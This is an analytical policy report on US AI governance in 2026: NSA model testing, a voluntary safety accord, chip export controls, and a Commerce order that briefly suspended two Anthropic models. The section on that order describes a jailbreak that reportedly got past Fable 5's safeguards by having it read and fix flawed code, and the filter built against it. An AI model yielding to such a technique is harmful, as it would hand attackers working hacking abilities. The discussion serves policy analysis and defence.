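The proposed first look raises a different problem, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It would learn of a weakness before many of the people who need to fix it, and would have a reason to delay the warning while its own analysts exploited it. That does not seem to have happened here, since VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But a rule giving the NSA the first look would still let the agency decide each time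 whether to delay.

### The September accord and the task force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to check themselves, whereas under Executive Order 14409 the government tests a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more critically summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

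On 3 December, the companies and the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The accord is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Stan reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

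The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have a common standard to audit against. They can use the time to learn how each company operates, but their first findings may be hard to compare. This kind of audit might also find that a company followed its safety procedures perfectly, but the model could still be dangerous if the procedures were poor.

The accord also covers a different group of companies from the government's testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers known to have such agreements. A company's participation in one scheme is therefore weak evidence that it participates in another, and no official list shows who has joined the framework under Executive Order 14409.

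VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly helped Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, get the job of leading the task force. Clayton's earlier career may also have helped. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies listed on the stock market, and the accord's internal controls, outside audits and board oversight closely resemble what American law requires for those companies' accounts. However, executives who certify false accounts can go to prison, while a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

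The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027, after the companies' control standards are due. The task force has asked the president's science and technology advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. This scope is much wider than that of Executive Order 14409, which covers cyber abilities. It could lead to reviews of models for biological risk, but the task force cannot create a new duty for companies unless a law authorizes it.

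### Is this licensing in all but name?

Conner's title refers to a "de facto" licensing system. Comparing the process with an ordinary licence, such as the one a company needs to run a nuclear power station, helps to test that claim.

| Feature of a licence | Executive Order 14409 | Known practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need permission first | No, taking part is voluntary | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly only after clearance |
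| Officials can refuse | Section 3 gives no such power | VandeHei alone reports that they rejected or pulled back several models |
| Companies face a penalty if they go ahead anyway | None | No known case of a company that did |
| Applicants can read the criteria | The threshold is secret | The White House has not published the framework |
| Applicants can appeal | No procedure | No known appeal |

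The administration's account fits the first three rows of the order's text. Trump presented the framework as voluntary and denied creating a licence. The companies' behaviour doesn't disprove this, since a developer might delay a model because it shares the government's concern or wants to avoid blame for a serious attack. Altman's remarks suggest that at least one chief executive accepts the government's role in code-breaking research.

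Nobody has tested the claim that the process is voluntary. It would be good evidence for the claim if a leading developer had declined a request and released its model without consequences, but no such case is known. Companies can feel pressure to comply even without a threat, because the government is also their customer and controls their export licences.

"Licensing" is still too strong a word for the industry as a whole, because small and foreign developers can release models without speaking to anyone in the US government. The word is closer to the truth for the few American companies with the most capable models, which seem to face an informal veto. Officials have used that veto openly at least once on a model and reportedly also on research.

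For those companies, the arrangement may be worse than licensing in some respects. The last two rows of the table list protections that licensing normally gives applicants. A company that is refused a licence can usually find out why, correct the problem or go to court, while one that receives an informal request has to guess what will satisfy the officials who made it.

Critics on the left and right have some common ground. Conner, who has led technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objects to how little the public knows about the framework. Khanna and Budd, members of Congress from opposite parties, have made similar complaints. People who want more oversight can object that a secret process gives Congress and the public nothing to check, and those who want less can object that it lets officials hold back a product without Congress passing a law, roughly the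 kind of burden that Trump promised to remove. The process also favours large companies, which can afford staff in Washington and get invited to briefings.

Informality lets agencies respond quickly to new risks and change the arrangement as models improve. Officials learned of the code-breaking results and issued a warning within months, far faster than Congress could have written a law. VandeHei, who describes the arrangement as a secret regime, still calls the government's response "smart, proactive thinking". But agencies can act quickly in an emergency without keeping the framework for routine reviews secret, and an arrangement that depends on goodwill may not survive a change of president or a serious quarrel with a developer.

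### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could turn the voluntary process into a general requirement, and it had not done so by early December 2026. The best-known proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they complied with it. The tests could be classified and would cover hacking and other risks, including the risk that a model might escape human control.

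A developer that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The executive order has no such penalty. Even so, the minimum fine might not deter the largest companies. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, it would be less than 2 per cent of daily revenue.

Under the bills to license private organisations as inspectors, the government would regulate the inspectors more closely than the models. The agencies would probably still need their own tests for anything that depends on secrets about weapons or code-breaking.

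| | Executive Order 14409 | Risk Evaluation Act | Licensed private checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA and other agencies | The Department of Energy | Independent organisations |
| Risks covered | Cyber abilities | Several, including loss of control | Developers' safety claims |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Depends on the bill |
| How to undo it | A new order | A new statute | A new statute |

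Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to open licensing. Its computing threshold would be more predictable than the NSA's secret one but would miss small models with dangerous capabilities. Congress could combine a computing threshold with capability tests by requiring the largest developers to submit their models and letting specialists choose the tests. It would also have to decide whether officials could block a release or only delay it, and how quickly a developer could challenge their decision in court.

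## How do dual-use controls limit chips and computing power?

An American company needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to China, and the government can refuse to grant one. Executive Order 14409 gives the government no such power to refuse, and a company can decline to show the NSA a new model. Officials have used export controls mostly on hardware. Since October 2022 they have tried to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can get, first by restricting chip sales and now also by restricting the rental of chips in other countries.

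### How officials decide on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of dual-use items and gives each an export control classification number. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Computers that contain such chips come under 4A090. An exporter looks up the number and then the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for China and none for Britain. The bureau can also require a licence for a particular company, or for a purpose such as supercomputing, even when the item would not normally need one for that country.

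The rules also set how officials review an application. Officials nearly always refuse applications subject to a "presumption of denial", but they weigh the facts of each sale when the rules require case-by-case review.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review export licence applications along with Commerce. An executive order from 1995 gives the three departments 30 days to make a recommendation and counts silence as consent. Defence officials judge what the item would add to a foreign army's abilities, and whether a civilian buyer is likely to pass it on. The intelligence services have no vote but supply information about buyers. They may know things an exporter would struggle to find out, such as that a small trading company in a third country belongs to a weapons maker.

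If the departments disagree, a Commerce official who chairs a joint committee decides. The other departments can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The Department of Defense therefore cannot veto a licence alone, though it can make an approval slow and politically awkward. It has more power over the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive some or all American goods. The departments add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so Defense can block a removal.

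### Why chips?

AI developers need data, skilled people, good methods and a great deal of computing power. Methods can spread through published papers and data can cross a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, sell and ship. A leading developer also needs many thousands of chips, so smuggling a few makes little difference.

Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. US export regulations apply to much of this supply chain because they also cover foreign-made chips that use US technology, as the Compute Law Blog explains.

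### Measuring a chip

The US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip usually performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the calculation tends to give the same result at either length. If the results differ, the higher one counts.

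Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The main control begins at a TPP of 4,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip, so that a company cannot escape the control by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed, in gigabytes a second | Treatment of sales to China under the January 2026 rule |
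|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a TPP just below 2,400, where a lower band of controlled chips began. But its memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 does this much better than you would expect from its TPP. According to the Compute Law Blog, the January 2026 rule now allows case-by-case review for a chip if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory speed is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X falls narrowly within both limits, which suggests that officials set them to fit products already on sale.

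### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes new classifications for advanced chips and computers, and controls on items for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the H800, which kept most of the computing power of its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, which extended the controls to the H800.

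The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever their data centres were. A Chinese company could otherwise have bought chips for a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to most of the world in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions.
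- Most other countries faced caps. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* adds that the rule created three licence exceptions and a control on closed model weights, which developers keep private. The control, classified as 4E091 (E stands for technology), applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models.

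Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and several partner countries had objected to the caps. Middle-tier countries had reason to resent them, since the caps could prevent a country from building the data centres it wanted even if it had no dispute with the United States.

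The Biden administration had moved the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different part of the regulations as part of the Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). When the bureau stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. The bureau did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it said the requirement had not lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the requirement remained fully in force throughout. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the administration "left the door open" over the same year, and reports that nobody knows how many chips were shipped as a result. The requirement may have remained in force legally, but it will not have stopped many shipments if exporters thought it had lapsed.

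### Legal sales to China

The Trump administration has also allowed some sales to China itself. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product, that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips' performance.

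Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that sellers must also check who the customer is and guard against remote use by others. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25 per cent tariff and a 50 per cent cap on volume. The tariff gives the government a financial interest in sales that its security staff may want to refuse.

Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies. The policy for H200-class chips now looks more like managed trade than a ban.

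### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they could not buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where the chips could not be shipped.

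Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the main control in a new rule that took effect on 19 November. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies across data centres that share work as a single system. It also covers chips a data centre already owns if the owner later starts to use them this way.

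The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials think buyers there are more likely than most to pass chips on. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the only control-list entry written for model weights. However, officials had used other export powers against Anthropic's models in June.

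The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H200s, or 333 of the newer B200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster had roughly 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit. With 757 chips of similar power, the same training would take about five months instead of two. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power from one data centre to train a model like V3, but not one of the much larger models that have followed. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, which would work well for serving users but would be awkward for a single training run because the chips must exchange data constantly.

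Morrison Foerster warn that some of the rule's claims about earlier data centre deals are open to dispute. Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat probably works on a company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but it may matter less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, with writing the rule. It is unusual for an agency to credit others with its own regulation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused Commerce of acting late against Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*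 (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the dispute and suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Commerce was late because of diplomacy rather than a gap in the law.

### The defence bill

Three chip measures are part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act concerns tracking chips after sale. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

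The Overwatch Act entered the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to all three measures on 3 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that they were in the House text released on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due before the House rules committee the next day, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

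The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes provisions on warships, water projects and forests as well as the chip measures. Members who want to stop the chip measures would have to vote against the whole bill.

The Blackwell ban would change little at first, since the administration already refuses to let such chips go to China. It would mainly stop the president from trading them away in a negotiation. The H200 would remain available case by case. A separate bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, and would presumably give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

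### Do the controls work?

In the best-known **smuggling** case, American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though nobody has proved it in court. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 300,000 chips, six times the Diffusion Rule's standard cap for a whole country. Nobody has said publicly how many of them reached China.

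Enforcement was slow. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but Bessent was still complaining about late restrictions in November 2026. The Chip Security Act addresses the difficulty of tracking chips after they leave the factory, where they are easy to count.

Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. For a developer in Beijing, a rented chip in Malaysia is nearly as useful as a smuggled one, and such rentals could be legal until November. The chip controls of 2022 to 2026 were therefore never fairly tested. It is too early to judge the new rule, since existing data centres have until February to comply.

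Estimates cited by Reuters' source put Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones, a smaller gap than one would expect if the controls had left Chinese developers very short of computing power. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a clearer gap in hacking ability. Introl, which sells data centre services, argues that the controls have widened the gap in computing power itself. All of this may be true, because Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with more efficient training, published research and, if the American agencies are right, distillation of American models.

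The controls may have worked even if the gap is small, because Chinese models might have been level or ahead without them, though nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls may also have effects that don't show up in a comparison of the best models. A developer with few chips can still train one excellent model but has less capacity to run experiments and serve customers.

**Chinese developers' statements** support the view that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Chinese companies have also gone to considerable trouble and expense to get American chips. This is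 better evidence than their statements, since a company may exaggerate its difficulties, for instance to win subsidies at home.

The controls have probably made Chinese AI slower and more expensive to develop without keeping it far behind. The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much slower.

### Do they help China's own chip industry?

China's government opposes the controls, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its objection to the measures in the defence bill. Critics in the West worry instead that the controls will help China's chipmakers. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, even if the chips are worse. Huawei then gets money to improve its chips, and programmers learn to write software for them. In ten years China might have a chip industry beyond the reach of American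 rules, and might sell its chips to everyone else. American officials already take Huawei seriously as a competitor. In May 2025 they warned companies that using its Ascend chips could break US export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway and would not have given it up if American companies had sold it more chips. Beijing set up a large national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. In 2025, when Washington allowed sales of the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese chipmakers are also held back less by a lack of money than by being unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines.

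The reply is convincing about China's intentions but less so about how fast China would progress. Subsidies alone do not give a chipmaker demanding customers, and the controls have sent Huawei many of them. The disagreement is largely about when AI will matter most. Someone who expects that to be the next two or three years will accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in exchange for a delay now, but someone who expects a long contest may not.

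The present mixture of bans and approved sales is hard to defend on either view. Chinese companies can buy enough H200s to ease their shortage, but Washington has changed its policy so often that relying on those chips would be unwise, which gives the companies good reason to keep buying domestic ones too. Limits on chipmaking machines avoid part of this problem because they slow Huawei's suppliers directly, but they require the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies would lose sales.

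## Can export law stop the release of an AI model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take two AI models off the market for 18 days. Officials had applied export controls to chips for years, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have extended them to some model weights, but nobody had used them to restrict online access to a model. The order worked within hours because Anthropic, an American company, could switch both models off. A similar order would do very little to restrict access to a Chinese model that anyone can download. No court has ruled on whether the June order was lawful.

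### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

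That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

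Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences. But Lutnick required an individual application, and under the rule he cited, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. These conditions amounted to a ban for a mass-market product.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. A report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, apparently prompted him to act. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak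 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A group linked to China had also reportedly gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that if officials recalled every model with a weakness of that kind, no developer could release a new one. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing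 how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

These results suggest that the flaws in the report were easy to find. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a jailbreak that works on easy tasks may also work on harder ones. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave no access to Mythos 5's advanced skills, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government does not appear to have published any evidence of its own.

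### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, was the first to become available again. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

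Lutnick withdrew the order for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged more innocent coding requests.

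The shutdown also affected the government's own work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people who said parts of the NSA lost the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The teams that attack the NSA's own networks to find weaknesses had reportedly been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. That month, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies urged companies to patch their systems faster.

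Other agencies might have foreseen this if Commerce had formally consulted them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that the departments that review ordinary licence applications do not have to approve this kind of letter.

Kessler also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" from Amazon. He said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI was the part of Commerce that assessed models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with an unacceptable risk, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

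### The legal authority

In an **is-informed letter**, Commerce tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are confidential, though Commerce often issues public rules on the same subject later. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

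Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the letter. The first was the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the export regulations. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows officials to require a licence for "specific exports" that might reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few countries under stricter embargoes.

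The rule defines a military-intelligence use narrowly, as work on weapons and other military items. But it also covers military-intelligence users, such as Russia's GRU, wherever they are. The GRU could presumably open an account in a third country, so the government has a reasonable argument for controlling exports to friendly countries too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the finding of risk some factual basis. The government has a much harder task in describing every use of a product by every foreigner as a specific export.

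The second ground was a provision on **interim controls** for emerging technology in section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Congress passed it in 2018 as part of the Export Control Reform Act. The section has the president lead several departments in identifying technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider what foreign countries are developing, whether a control would work and how it would affect development in the US. They must also let the public comment.

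Kessler's explanation therefore works better for the first ground than for the second. Commerce may not need other departments' approval to send an is-informed letter, but Congress expected several departments to help decide what counts as an emerging technology. The government could reply that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait. But unless officials had started before the launch, they would still have to explain how they identified these two models as an emerging technology in the three days after it.

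The order applied to users inside the United States through the **deemed export** rule. BIS's *Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, because an engineer who has studied a secret design can take the knowledge home. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. A French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa would count as a foreign person, but a French colleague with a green card would not. The rule covers a foreign person's use of Claude only if that person receives technology or source code by using it.

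### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What the government controls | Who needs a licence to receive it | Does export law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreigners who would obtain a copy, including some of the developer's staff | Probably |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Possibly |
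| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtful |

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

The government's more promising theory is that export law covers the model's dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If certain hacking tools are controlled items, an answer that explains how to build one might count as technology, and Anthropic would clearly release it by sending it to the user. But Lutnick did not name any such items or limit his order to such answers, so a foreign lawyer who wanted Fable 5 to summarise a contract also needed a licence.

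The last and broadest theory is that any use of a model is an export of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". A user sends a question and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, source code or design. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

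The bureau's advisory opinions on cloud computing, which had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, support the same conclusion. They treat the use of software on someone else's computers as a service, provided the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its advice, but a court may be sceptical if it does so suddenly and without giving reasons.

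In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take this as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. The rule on rented computing power that Morrison Foerster describe, in force since 19 November 2026, supports the same reading, because it requires licences for the chips in the data centres and does not treat the rental itself as an export.

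The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but expressly excludes **object code**, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. With a lot of effort, a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make access to object code a release, the possibility of copying a model should not make access to the model a release either. The comparison helps Anthropic only with users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that the model stays where it is and only its answers are sent abroad.

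The government's best reply is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because it means those answers carry part of what makes the original valuable. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers distil its models, which would make it awkward for the company to tell a court that the danger is remote. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so someone who asks ten a day is not copying the model. The risk would justify a control on bulk use or suspicious accounts much better than one on all foreigners. Distillation also produces a new model with similar skills, and it is not clear that export law treats a skill as a controlled item.

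### Published software and free speech

The export regulations do not apply to published software, which Harvard Law Review describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic. This defence seems weaker than the argument about release, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic would also have trouble arguing both that its users never receive the model and that it has published it.

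American sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials". That exemption limits the president's emergency economic powers, but Lutnick relied on a different statute, so it would not apply to his action even if it covers a model's answers.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, applies whichever statute officials use. Users could argue that the order stopped them from receiving lawful information. The government would probably answer that it was controlling a tool for breaking into computers and was not trying to restrict opinions. Hoefer writes that the legal disputes over encryption in the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code, so arguing that software is speech is not enough to defeat a control. But the order also cut people off from essays, translations and medical explanations. A court that took the free-speech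 claim seriously would ask why officials had not chosen a narrower restriction.

Anthropic might also have claimed that officials were punishing it for its views. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Department of Defense's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found that the decision violated the company's constitutional rights and wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

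Her ruling did not concern the export order, and the evidence that the order was retaliatory is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and Lutnick lifted the controls after the company made changes.

### The government's best case

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with a set of filters. If the filters fail, a foreign intelligence service can use that ability without stealing the weights, and from a security agency's point of view the harm is much the same as if the weights had been stolen. An official who knew the filters might have failed could not wait for Congress to pass a bill on remote access.

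The order's breadth is easier to defend than it first appears. A ban covering only users in China and Russia would have achieved little, because people in China can already use relay services to reach American models that are not sold there, and a foreign spy can pose as a customer in Canada. An order aimed at all foreigners would also have left a gap, even if Anthropic had been able to apply it, because a spy can pose as an American customer.

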